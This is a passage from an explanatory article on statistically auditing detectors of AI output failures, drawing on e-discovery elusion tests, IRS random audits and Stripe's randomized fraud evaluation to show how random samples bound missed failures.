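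The further search was reasonable, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. Deal Genius had sampled one document in 246, so there was an 89% chance that the sample would include none of the 28. A random sample is good for estimating how many relevant documents were missed, and the two found in this one imply about 490 in the whole null set, with a 95% interval from roughly 60 to 1,780. A targeted search is a good way to find such documents, and finding 28 with a well-chosen search term is consistent with that estimate.

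The elusion rate can be misleading because adding irrelevant documents to the pile lowers it. Favro noted that the null set probably contained many emails from outside the scope of discovery. Removing them would have raised the rate without changing the number of relevant documents missed. Similarly, millions of trivial replies in an AI system's log may make the failure rate below the threshold look reassuringly small.

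Favro gives 2% as an example of an elusion rate below which the parties might decide not to search further. In this case, that rate would have meant about 11,800 missed documents, while the search before the test had produced only 54.

### Why labels from the selected documents are not enough

Random sampling would be unnecessary if the labels of the selected documents could somehow establish how many relevant ones the search had missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that they can't. Let $p_0$ be the share of all items that the selection rule excludes, and let $r$ be the missed mass, the share of all items that are both relevant and excluded. Suppose a procedure calculates an upper limit $T$ on the missed mass. It may use the rule's decision on every item, any amount of unlabelled data, and labels from the selected items only. Suppose also that the limit is valid with a probability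 of at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true labels are:

$$P(r \le T) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Proposition 3 then states that

$$P(T \ge p_0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With high probability, the limit is therefore no lower than the one obtained by assuming that every excluded item is relevant.

To prove this, take any collection of documents and a second collection that is identical except that every excluded document is relevant. The procedure receives the same information in both cases, so it returns the same limit. In the second collection the missed mass is $p_0$, so a valid limit must be at least $p_0$ with probability $1-\delta$. The same must therefore be true in the first collection.

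Proposition 3 extends the worst-case bound for a single threshold to every analysis of the selected items, including randomised ones. It also applies to pooled detector versions. With thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6, it covers the outputs below 0.6 and those between 0.6 and 0.9 that arrived while the threshold was 0.9, because it does not assume, as pooling does, that there was no drift. Assuming that failures become rarer as scores fall would lower the bound, but testing that assumption would require labels from the excluded pile.

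### How many labels an audit needs

The simplest result to interpret is a sample that contains no failures. If a share $q$ of the excluded outputs are failures, a random sample of $n$ contains none with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the formula the rule of three. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the failure rate in the excluded pile is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, the limit is about 0.1%. Grossman and Cormack give a limit of 0.23% for 1,600 documents with no relevant ones. This is slightly above 3/1,600 (0.19%) and matches an error probability of 2.5% instead of 5%.

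A random sample of the excluded pile can contain no failures even when the pile contains hundreds. In the original example, 413 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs are failures, and a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 29% of the time. The 95% upper limit would then be about 980 failures, which is correct but not very reassuring. Finding one failure raises the limit considerably. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 300 labels from 70,000 excluded sentences and an error probability of 2.5%. The limit is 853 missed sentences if the sample contains no relevant ones, 1,287 if it contains one, and 1,668 if it contains two.

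Lawyers often use samples of about 2,400 documents because a standard formula gives this size for a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack object that such a margin is useless for rare items. In Deal Genius's null set, that margin would be many times the estimated number of relevant documents. The exact interval is much narrower, but reviewers can calculate it only after labelling the sample.

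An auditor might hope to save labels by choosing each document in light of what the previous ones revealed. Theorem 13 of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari limits how much this can help. Let $N_0$ be the number of excluded items, and suppose the auditor wants to certify that fewer than $m$ of them are relevant. The audit has to meet two conditions:

- If $m$ or more excluded items are relevant, it wrongly certifies with a probability of at most $\delta$.
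- If no excluded items are relevant, it succeeds in certifying with a probability of at least $1-\beta$.

Let $T$ now stand for the number of different excluded items the auditor labels. When none of the excluded items are relevant, the average of $T$ must satisfy

$$E[T] \ge (1-\beta-\delta)\frac{N_0}{m}.$$

The proof starts with an excluded pile that contains no relevant items, then makes $m$ randomly chosen items in it relevant. Each item the auditor would have labelled is among them with probability $m/N_0$, so the auditor labels at least one of them with probability at most $mT/N_0$. If the auditor labels none of them, every label is the same as before, so the audit ends with the same certificate, which is now false. The probability of a false certificate is therefore at least $1-\beta-mE[T]/N_0$. Since this probability must not exceed $\delta$, rearranging gives the theorem. Labelling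 all the selected items as well would not help, because making excluded items relevant does not change any label outside the excluded pile.

A simple random sample comes close to this minimum. Corollary 15 states that the necessary number of labels grows in proportion to $N_0/m$, and that a random sample of at most $(N_0/m)\ln(1/\delta)+1$ items is enough. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, even the cleverest audit could reduce the number of labels by a factor of only about 3.3. For the 99,000 unflagged outputs, the numbers are as follows:

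| Number of hidden failures to rule out | Minimum average number of labels for any audit | Labels in a simple random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 89 | 297 |
| 100 or more | 891 | 2,922 |
| 10 or more | 8,910 | 25,628 |

If the log doubles in size, ruling out 100 hidden failures takes about twice as many labels, but ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about the same number, because $m$ grows in proportion to $N_0$.

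The theorem covers the favourable case in which the detector has missed nothing, but real detectors usually miss something. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs would contain about four failures, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 900 failures in the whole pile. Since the experts know of 400 failures above the threshold, the operator can conclude that the detector catches at least 400 of 1,300, or 31%. The true figure is 49%, and the original log was compatible with any figure from 0.4% to 100%.

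These limits assume that reviewers label the sample correctly. To allow for relevant items that reviewers miss, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the limit by $s$, the minimum share of relevant items that reviewers recognise. Grossman and Cormack think a single unaided reviewer is unlikely to exceed about 70% recall, measured against an independent review. With $s = 0.7$, the rule of three becomes about $4.3/n$.

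ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read. Grossman and Cormack's protocol combines 1,600 documents that the classifier excluded with 400 that reviewers rejected and 400 that they selected for the other side. An independent reviewer labels all 2,400 without knowing which group each came from. It also makes sense to hide the detector's score from experts who label AI outputs, since an expert who sees a score of 0.1 may expect to find nothing wrong.

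### When relevant items are rare

A detector can miss a large share of the failures even when the limit on the missed mass is low. If $\pi$ is the share of all items that are relevant and $r$ is the missed mass, recall is $1-r/\pi$. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of a collection in which 1% of items are relevant and an audit certifies a missed mass of at most 0.5%. Of 10,000 items, 100 are relevant and up to 50 of those may be missed, so the guaranteed recall is only 50%. In the AI example, the same limit would allow 500 hidden failures alongside the 400 known ones, for a guaranteed recall of 44%.

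*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) proposes a rule for when to stop screening. Researchers read abstracts in order of predicted relevance, then switch to a random sample of the unread ones. They stop when the sample contains few enough relevant abstracts to reject the hypothesis that recall is below their target.

Suppose 10,000 abstracts are unread and the target is to find 95% of the relevant studies. If the researchers have already found 950, they can miss 50, so they have to rule out 51 or more in the unread pile. That takes a sample of about 570 abstracts with no relevant studies among them. If they have found only 95, they have to rule out six or more, which takes a sample of about 3,900. With a tenth as many relevant studies, the sample has to be nearly seven times as large.

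In simulations of six scenarios, the rule stopped too early about 5% of the time, as intended. On data from past reviews, it cut the reading by a modest 17% on average. A rule meant to cut more without sampling the unread pile cannot guarantee its recall.

Extrapolating from a random sample taken at the start is less reliable. *When to stop reviewing* (2026) describes a method in which researchers find five relevant studies in a sample of 100, infer that there are 500 in a collection of 10,000, and stop reading when they have found that many. But five in 100 is compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,130 relevant studies in the collection. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated that, with a sample of 1,000 from a collection of 20,000 containing 500 relevant documents, the method would both achieve 95% recall and save some reading only 23% of the time. Researchers still disagree about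 when to stop, according to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* (2025).

### One sample for several thresholds

An operator choosing between thresholds needs a limit for each one. Lowering the threshold on a given score only removes documents from the excluded pile, so the pile for the highest threshold contains all the others. One random sample from that pile is enough for every threshold fixed in advance.

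For each threshold, the operator uses only the sampled outputs that score below it. Those outputs are a random sample of everything below that threshold, so the usual limit applies to them. With $M$ thresholds, each limit gets an error probability of $\delta/M$, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most $\delta$. This is Theorem 17 of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari.

The earlier example had thresholds of 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose the operator samples 1,000 of the 99,000 outputs that score below 0.9, and the experts find four failures. About 960 of the sampled outputs score below 0.6, and suppose these include two of the failures. With two thresholds, each limit has an error probability of 2.5%.

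| Threshold | Unflagged outputs | Sampled outputs below it | Failures among them | Upper limit on hidden failures | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 4 | about 1,010 | 413 |
| 0.6 | 95,000 | 960 | 2 | about 710 | 213 |

The operator can compare these limits before choosing a threshold, because both hold at once with 95% confidence. Adding more thresholds takes little extra labeling if they share a sample. To certify that an excluded pile has a failure rate of at most 1%, the operator needs 299 labels with no failures for one threshold, or 528 for each of ten. Ten separate samples would take 5,280 labels. A shared sample only has to be large enough that 528 of its outputs fall below the lowest threshold, since that pile contains the fewest sampled outputs.

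If the operator also fixes a target in advance, each threshold can be tested at the full 5% error probability. Under Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's Theorem 19, the operator must test the thresholds from lowest to highest, stop at the first one that fails, and use the last one that passed. The number of hidden failures can only rise with the threshold, so the operator can end up with a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold wrongly passes. The chance of that error is at most 5%, however many thresholds are on the list.

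Suppose the target is at most 1,000 hidden failures. At the full 5%, the limits in the example are about 620 for a threshold of 0.6 and 900 for 0.9, so both pass and the operator can keep the threshold at 0.9. The limits in the table would have ruled out 0.9 and required 4,000 more reviews. But testing in sequence means the operator cannot change the target after seeing the results.

Relativity's tool lets users move a slider to change the cut-off after reviewers have labelled the validation sample. Documents have scores from 0 to 4, so there are four useful cut-offs. An ordinary 95% interval does not account for trying all four and keeping the one with the best result. Dividing the error probability by four would correct for this and raise the limit from a clean sample from about $3/n$ to $4.4/n$.

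Relativity samples from all documents, whether or not the tool selected them. To set the same limit on the missed mass, a clean sample of this kind needs about $1/p_0$ times as many labels as one from the excluded pile. In Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example, where the rule excludes 70% of the sentences, this means 431 labels instead of 300. For a detector that excludes 99% of outputs, it takes only about 1% more labels. Sampling all outputs can then be better, because the same sample also covers detector versions with different scoring models, whose excluded piles are not nested.

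### Keeping audit labels out of training

All of these certificates require the operator to fix the detector, or the list of candidate thresholds, before anyone sees the audit labels, so nobody may use those labels to build or adjust the detector they are meant to certify. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow any amount of experimentation beforehand, and the audit can adapt to its results if it follows a plan fixed in advance.

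Suppose, as an extreme case, that the sample of 1,000 contains four failures and a developer trains a new detector that memorises them. It flags those four and everything the old detector flagged, but nothing else. The remaining 996 sampled outputs contain no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 297 hidden failures, when there are actually 409. The limit is too low because the rule allows for a 5% chance that a sample contains no failures by luck, whereas the new detector was trained in a way that guaranteed this result.

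A real detector would also learn something general from the four failures and might catch others like them. It would still tend to perform better on the outputs it was trained on than on the rest of the pile, so the old sample would overstate its performance. A developer who learns only that a detector failed an audit, adjusts it, and tests it again on the same sample has still used the audit labels to design it.

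When experts are scarce, developers have good reason to want the audit labels for training. The random sample adds only four failures to the 400 from the flagged outputs, but those four are the only known examples of what the detector misses. Developers could set aside half of the sample for training before anyone sees the labels. That half would contain only about two failures, however, and finding none in the other 500 outputs would put an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate, instead of the 0.3% possible with all 1,000.

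The simplest solution is to use the sample to certify the current detector, then release its labels for training and draw a new sample for the next version. An operator of an AI system needs new samples anyway, because the system keeps producing outputs, whereas a lawyer's archive is fixed. A certificate for last month's log covers this month's only if there has been no drift. If the operator samples some outputs every day, each new detector version can be audited on labels collected after its developers finished it, and those labels can then help train the next version.

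## Tax audits: whether a model can stand in for returns nobody audited

Random review below the threshold takes expert time, while a model can predict the missing labels with almost no extra work. Checking whether those predictions add up to the right total is hard because it requires labels for cases that normally go unreviewed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has such labels because it audits thousands of randomly chosen tax returns alongside the ones it suspects. Researchers could therefore measure the error of a model trained mostly on suspicious returns.

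### Two kinds of audit

Operational audits aim to collect unpaid tax. A risk model called the Discriminant Function (DIF) scores each return, and a return that probably needs a large correction is more likely to be audited. Auditors then focus on specific issues.

The National Research Program (NRP) measures how much tax people fail to report. It groups taxpayers by income and claimed tax credits, picks returns at random within each group, and has auditors check almost every line. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) puts the random sample at about 15,000 returns a year.

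The IRS trains its risk model, DIF, only on random audits, and it also leaves operational audits out of its estimate of misreported individual income. A detector trained on experts' labels for flagged outputs instead learns from selected cases. The IRS's approach keeps selection bias out of both the model and the estimate, but it leaves most audit results unused. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether auditing a single selection of returns could both find unpaid tax and measure it.

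### A simulation with known answers

They used NRP audits for 2006 to 2014, with 500 variables per return, mostly amounts that taxpayers enter on the form. Every return in this sample had been audited, so they could treat the sample as a complete population and hide the audit results from each selection method. Each year, a method chose 600 of about 11,000 returns, received the audit results a year later, and then estimated the average correction across all returns. In the first two years, all methods chose at random. They repeated the simulation 20 times, each time with a different 80% of the sample.

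Every method used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the correction each return would need. Greedy selection takes the 600 returns with the highest predictions, so it works like a flag threshold. Epsilon-greedy selection makes each choice at random with a fixed probability, here 10%, and otherwise takes the return with the highest prediction. Optimism-based selection adds a bonus to the prediction when the trees disagree, which favours returns that might need a large correction. Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS) takes the 480 returns with the highest predictions and draws the other 120 at random with known, unequal probabilities.

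In the table below, revenue is the total unreported tax found over nine years. Bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average correction, and "no change" means a correction of less than $200.

| Selection | Basis of the estimate | Revenue | Bias | Standard deviation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Optimism, small bonus | Model | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
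| Optimism, large bonus | Model | $40.7 million | 15.6% | 10.2% | 40.7% |
| Epsilon-greedy | Model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy | Random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| ABS-1 | Weighted audits | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS-2 | Weighted audits | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

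All the methods except fully random selection found similar amounts of tax, and their confidence intervals overlap. The estimates of the average correction differ much more.

### How wrong the model was

When the method chose returns by score alone and the model filled in the rest, the estimate was off by 16.4% on average. The standard deviation was 8.8%, so repeated estimates would have been fairly close to each other but not to the true figure.

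About 60 random audits a year reduced the bias to 6.1%. A larger random share doesn't necessarily remove the rest. In a second test, Henderson and colleagues predicted people's incomes from census data, and the bias was 7.5% with a random share of 20% and 7.3% with a share of 40%. All the model-based estimates in that test were too high. The published bias figures for the tax data are absolute values, so they don't show whether those estimates were too high or too low.

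The optimism bonus barely helped. It led to more audits of people with high incomes, whose corrections are hard to predict, but the average also depends on the many taxpayers who owe little or nothing.

A typical detector could do considerably worse than greedy selection did here. The forest was trained on 600 random audits before its first selection and on another 600 a year later, and it selected about 5% of the returns each year. Its predictions were also noisy enough that many of the selected returns resembled a random sample, and more than a third of them needed no change. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population. If a detector flags 1% of outputs and none have ever been labeled at random, a model has much less data to learn from.

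### Why the model fails without labels

Each tree in a random forest sorts returns into groups using yes-or-no questions about the form. It then predicts the same correction for every return in a group, which is the average among the audited ones. Suppose a group contains 1,000 small businesses. The IRS audited 50 of them because of warning signs and found that they owed an average of $3,000 more in tax. The other 950 owe $300 more each. The tree predicts $3,000 for all 1,000, or $3 million in total, but the true total is $435,000.

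Adding five random audits from the 950 removes most of the error if some entry on the form separates the two kinds of business, because the tree can then use that entry to split the group. Otherwise, the prediction falls only to about $2,755, because the five new labels are averaged equally with 50 others. Weighting each of the five by 190, the number of returns it represents, would bring the average to the correct $435. The weights in the study's model fits corrected for the NRP's sampling but not for each method's own selection, which may be why some bias remained even with a large random share.

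The model can also underestimate corrections. If a new way of hiding income looks harmless on the form, the model predicts small corrections and greedy selection passes over those returns. Audits correct overestimates, but underestimates can persist indefinitely because the returns that would reveal them aren't selected. A detector's low scores for a new kind of AI failure can persist in the same way.

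### Adaptive Bin Sampling

ABS still uses the forest to choose returns, but it does not rely on the forest's predictions for the estimate. After taking the 480 highest predictions, it groups the remaining returns into strata with similar predicted corrections. It then makes $m = 120$ draws. Each draw picks stratum $h$ with probability $q_h$ and a return at random within it. If the stratum contains $N_h$ returns, each of them has a selection probability of

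$$\pi_k = \frac{m\,q_h}{N_h}.$$

A parameter controls how strongly $q_h$ favours strata with high predictions. A minimum of 2.5% in ABS-1 and 5% in ABS-2 keeps every stratum in the draw. The 480 top returns have a weight of one and each randomly drawn return has a weight of $1/\pi_k$, so the Horvitz-Thompson proof applies however badly the forest predicts. Poor predictions make the draws less efficient but do not bias the estimate.

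The large standard deviation comes from the weights. Suppose the lowest stratum has 5,000 returns and a $q_h$ of 2.5%. ABS draws about three of them, each with a weight of about 1,667, so a single $3,000 correction adds $5 million to the estimated total.

The random audits from epsilon-greedy selection also give an unbiased estimate on their own. The 4.3% bias in the table is therefore due to chance, which is unsurprising because these estimates vary so much. The next table compares the two approaches.

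| Selection | Random audits a year | Standard deviation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, 10% random | 60 | 37.4% | $41.3 million |
| Epsilon-greedy, 20% random | 120 | 29.9% | $38.7 million |
| Epsilon-greedy, 40% random | 240 | 20.6% | $33.1 million |
| ABS-1 | 120 | 31.0% | $41.5 million |
| ABS-2 | 120 | 24.5% | $40.5 million |

With the same 120 random audits, ABS-2 had a smaller standard deviation than epsilon-greedy selection and found more tax. One reason is that ABS-2 keeps the labels from the top of the range, which the random-only estimate discards. An operator who samples below a threshold should likewise keep the flagged outputs in the estimate, with a weight of one.

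Adding randomness to a selection method does not always produce usable weights. In the census test, Henderson and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the plausible range of each return's prediction and selects the returns with the highest values. They ran the selection 1,000 times at each step to estimate each return's selection probability, and about 75% of the estimates were zero.

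### Why the most accurate estimate was not good enough

The model-based estimates look better when judged by root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. The error was 10.5% for epsilon-greedy selection with the model, compared with 26.8% for ABS-2 and 34.2% for ABS-1. Greedy selection, at 21.5%, also did better than either ABS version. Someone who needed an estimate for a single year and already knew these results would sensibly choose the model with 10% random audits.

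Henderson and colleagues still consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses when they come without a guarantee. They could measure the 6.1% bias only because they had audit results for every return in the simulation. A tax agency would have results only for the 600 returns it selected. It could compare the model's estimate with one based on its 60 random audits alone, but that estimate has a standard deviation of 37.4%, far too large to distinguish a bias of 6% from one of 16%.

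There was also a legal reason. Guidance from the White House budget office in 2018 required agencies to make "statistically valid" estimates of improper payments, and Henderson and colleagues interpret that phrase to mean unbiased. Guidance in 2021 gave agencies more discretion, but unbiased estimates remained a priority for the IRS.

The simulation's small budget also favours the model. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a standard deviation of 14.7% with 600 random audits would be about 3% with 14,000, close to the size of the NRP in those years. That is half the bias of the best model-based estimate, and that bias need not shrink as the number of audits grows. The comparison is rough because the NRP uses a stratified design, not a simple random sample.

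### What random audits cost

Choosing every return at random would have found 71% less unpaid tax than greedy selection, which is a strong argument against making all audits random. Choosing only a small share at random gives up much less tax. ABS-1 found $2.1 million less than greedy selection over nine years, or about 5%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Audits also burden taxpayers. At the rates in the table, 219 of 600 audits result in no change under greedy selection, 226 under ABS-1 and 319 under fully random selection. An NRP audit examines nearly the whole return, so a person who reported everything correctly may have to document all of it. Henderson and colleagues note that such audits can seem unfair and may reduce future compliance.

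This objection is older than the NRP. The NRP's predecessor covered about 50,000 individual returns in each round, roughly every three years, according to *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data* by B. Erard & Associates. The *2025 Purple Book* (2024), by the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers within the IRS, describes a 1995 congressional hearing on the earlier programme. Many felt that the selected taxpayers were "bearing the brunt of a research project" for everyone else's benefit. Proposals included compensating them and waiving any tax, interest and penalties that resulted from the audits.

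Random audits may also deter underreporting. People who know they will never be audited have less reason to report their income honestly, so broad deterrence requires some uncertainty about who will be audited. Henderson and colleagues did not model this effect, and they describe the evidence on audits and deterrence as mixed.

Random review of AI outputs can also affect people other than the experts, since the outputs may contain private conversations that no one would otherwise have read.

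### A smaller random sample since 2016

The NRP has shrunk considerably since the years in the simulation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviews federal agencies for Congress, and GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives these approximate sample sizes:

| Tax year | Returns sampled |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 14,200 |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 each |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

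The IRS attributed the reduction to declining resources. It selected half of the 2019 sample with a new process based on AI models, and stopped using the traditional process after that year. The new process first groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or recently unseen kinds of misreporting. It then draws a total of 1,500 returns at random from within these groups, and every return has a chance of being selected. From the remaining returns, the IRS selects 2,500 that are more likely to need a large correction. It skipped this second sample in 2020.

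This design is similar to ABS, except that the random draw comes first. The first sample preserves overlap, but it is only about a tenth the size of the old one. By the same square-root calculation, an estimate from 1,500 random audits would have a standard deviation of about 9%, larger than the 6.1% bias of the best model-based estimate. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples would make the tax gap estimate less certain, and that the agency was looking for ways to combine NRP results with operational audits. Having so few random audits makes a model more attractive, but it leaves fewer labels to check the model against.

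GAO's follow-up reports that by October 2024 the IRS had written part of a plan to evaluate the new process. In May 2025, officials said that work on a procedure for validating the models was on hold because of other priorities. Staff cuts have since strained audits of every kind. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports 17,517 audit and collection employees in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024.

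The published tax gap figures are extrapolated from older audits. The $696 billion projection for 2022 uses audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* (Johnson) explains that the IRS adjusted the older results to match the returns people filed in 2022. This corrects for changes in the mix of taxpayers, but it can't show whether similar taxpayers became more or less honest. The IRS had planned to publish a figure for 2023 in autumn 2025, but it was still unpublished in September 2026, according to *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026).

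### When a model can fill the gap

A model is safest when a random sample corrects its predictions. Let $m_k$ be the predicted failure probability for output $k$, and let $y_k$, $\pi_k$ and $S$ have the same meanings as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. Survey statisticians use the difference estimator:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{y_k - m_k}{\pi_k}\right).$$

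The first sum is the model's estimate of the total number of failures. The second estimates the model's total error from the reviewed outputs. If every $\pi_k$ is positive, the average of the second sum over repeated samples is exactly the error in the first, so the combined estimate is unbiased for any model. The operator must set the predictions without using the sampled labels, for the same reason that an operator cannot certify a detector with the audit labels used to train it.

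In the original example, there were 413 hidden failures and each unflagged output had a 1% chance of review. The estimate without a model averaged 813 failures, with a standard deviation of 202. A poor model might predict a 2% failure rate for every unflagged output. Used alone, it would put the total at 2,380 failures, but in the difference estimator the average is still 813 and the standard deviation rises only to 208. A better model might identify a group of 400 unflagged outputs, half of them failures, and predict the correct failure rate for that group and for the rest. The standard deviation then falls to 176. The improvement is modest because the other 213 failures remain hard to predict.

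Henderson and colleagues suggest that future work could use a model to help ABS reuse information from earlier years and so reduce its variance.

Extrapolation without a new random sample is harder to justify. It needs enough earlier random labels, drawn from the whole score range, to measure the model's error where its predictions will replace missing labels. Similar outputs must also still fail as often as they did when experts labelled them, and the decision must still be acceptable if the predictions are off by as much as the measured error. If no random labels were ever collected, the predictions are assumptions, and an operator should show how the answer changes under several plausible models.

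The labels must also mean the same thing across audits. Operational audits examine a few issues while NRP audits examine nearly the whole return, so a return with no correction in an operational audit might have had one in an NRP audit. Thorough audits also miss some unpaid tax, so the IRS uses a statistical adjustment to account for it. GAO reports that this adjustment raised the estimate of underreported individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. Random selection determines only which returns auditors examine, so it cannot check that adjustment.

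A biased model can still be useful for choosing what to review. In the simulation, audits chosen by greedy selection found the most tax, even though greedy selection gave the most biased population estimate. When Henderson and colleagues trained the forest only on random audits, as the IRS does with DIF, the audits it selected found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than when they trained it on targeted audits as well. An operator can therefore use all the labels to rank outputs for review, while basing the published failure rate on known, positive selection probabilities.

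## Card fraud: one randomized log for every later detector

With known, positive selection probabilities, an operator can also test detectors built after the labels came in. Engineers at Stripe, which processes online payments for other businesses, explained how they did this in talks between 2015 and 2018. The talks are Stripe's own account of its practice at the time, and their example numbers are made up.

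Stripe's system scores each card payment, or charge, by its risk of fraud. In the talks' main example, it blocks every charge that scores above 50. If a fraudulent charge goes through, the real cardholder usually notices and disputes it, and the merchant loses the money. This dispute serves as the fraud label. A blocked charge never gets a label because there is no payment to dispute.

Experts label the AI outputs above a flag threshold, whereas a payment processor learns the outcomes of charges below its threshold. Selection probabilities are still one or zero, so weighting fails as before, but the missing labels affect different figures. An operator with a flag threshold knows its detector's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are failures, but not how many failures it missed. A processor knows how much fraud it missed but not how many of the blocked charges were fraudulent, so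 neither the operator nor the processor can calculate recall.

### How a new model forgets

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Manapat describes training a fraud model on charges from January to September, validating it on October's, and putting it into production at the end of December. The two-month gap leaves time for disputes to arrive. The first model did well. A year later, the same procedure with the same features and algorithm produced a much worse model, in validation and in production. The first model had been blocking charges in the meantime, so most of the fraud it recognised was missing from the second model's training data. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think this explains such a large drop.

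Suppose 10,000 charges come through a service that hides the buyer's location, and 4,000 are fraudulent. The old model blocks 4,500, including 3,900 of the frauds. The other 5,500 include only 100 frauds, so a new model trained on them estimates the fraud risk of such charges at 1.8% instead of 40%. When it replaces the old model, it may let through most frauds like the 3,900 the old model blocked. Manapat's 2015 talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, warns that a new model will be biased towards the fraud its predecessor missed. Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* (2018) says that new models would "forget" how to detect the fraud that the old model caught.

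Validation on allowed charges can't measure how much previously blocked fraud a new model would miss, because the validation data lack that fraud too. The model could score well and still miss it. If the model scores poorly, that may be partly because the remaining fraud is harder to recognise.

One shortcut is to label every blocked charge as fraud. In the example, this would mislabel 600 legitimate charges, and the next model would learn to block others like them. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) treats this as label noise that affects each later model. Lenders have a similar problem because rejected loan applicants never get the chance to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a separate model to infer labels for some of these applicants, choosing cases where that model is confident, but these labels are still extrapolated.

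### Letting through one charge in twenty

Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the charges it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million charges score above the blocking threshold of 50. The system lets through 5,000 of these, and 4,000 are fraudulent, so the estimated precision is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds occur among the 900,000 charges below the threshold.

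Each fraud let through above the threshold has a weight of 20, so the 4,000 represent about 80,000. The model therefore catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%. Without the weights, recall would appear to be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. Without any randomly allowed charges, recall could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 100,000 were fraudulent, to 91%, if all were.

The same weights apply in training. The new model is trained on the charges below 50 with a weight of one and on the 5,000 let through with a weight of 20, but not on those that remained blocked. In the example with hidden locations, letting through 5% of the 4,500 blocked charges gives 225 charges, including about 195 frauds. Weighting these by 20 brings the totals back to 10,000 charges and 4,000 frauds, so the weighted training data has the correct risk of 40%.

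### A probability that falls as the score rises

Manapat considers it wasteful to let through the same share of charges at every score, because a charge that scores 51 could easily be legitimate, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent. He recommends letting charges through with a probability that falls as the score rises, and he suggests treating the resulting fraud losses as a budget. A company willing to lose $10,000 a month to fraud for the sake of evaluation should spend most of that near the threshold, where it is least certain whether a charge is fraudulent.

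For every charge, the system draws a random number and lets the charge through if the number is below the probability for its score. It then records the score, the probability, what the threshold alone would have done, and what the system actually did. Manapat's small example includes four charges that went through:

| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
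| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | Fraud |

The legitimate charge with a probability of 0.25 counts four times. Above the threshold of 50, the total weight is nine, of which five is fraud, so the precision is 5/9, or 56%. Fraud has a total weight of six across all scores, so the recall is 5/6, or 83%. The same four rows also give results for thresholds that Stripe had not used:

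| Block above | Weight blocked | Fraud in that weight | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Four charges are far too few for real conclusions, but the calculation is the same with millions.

When experts investigate the highest-scoring cases instead of blocking them, the probability of selection should rise with the score. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that investigates one claim at a time and updates its model after each. Each claim had two characteristics between 0 and 1, both with a true coefficient of 1. When the insurer always investigated the most suspicious claim, it chose one with both characteristics at 1 every time. It could learn only the sum of the coefficients from such claims, so values of 2 and 0 fit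 as well as 1 and 1. The estimates settled on wrong values however many claims it investigated.

Choosing claims at random in proportion to their predicted fraud probability led to the correct coefficients in the same simulations, which ran to 1,000 investigations and 50 repetitions. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works. They do show that their model needs no importance weights if selection depends only on past data and the assumed formula for fraud is correct. Weights are safer when the formula may be wrong.

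### Testing detectors that did not exist yet

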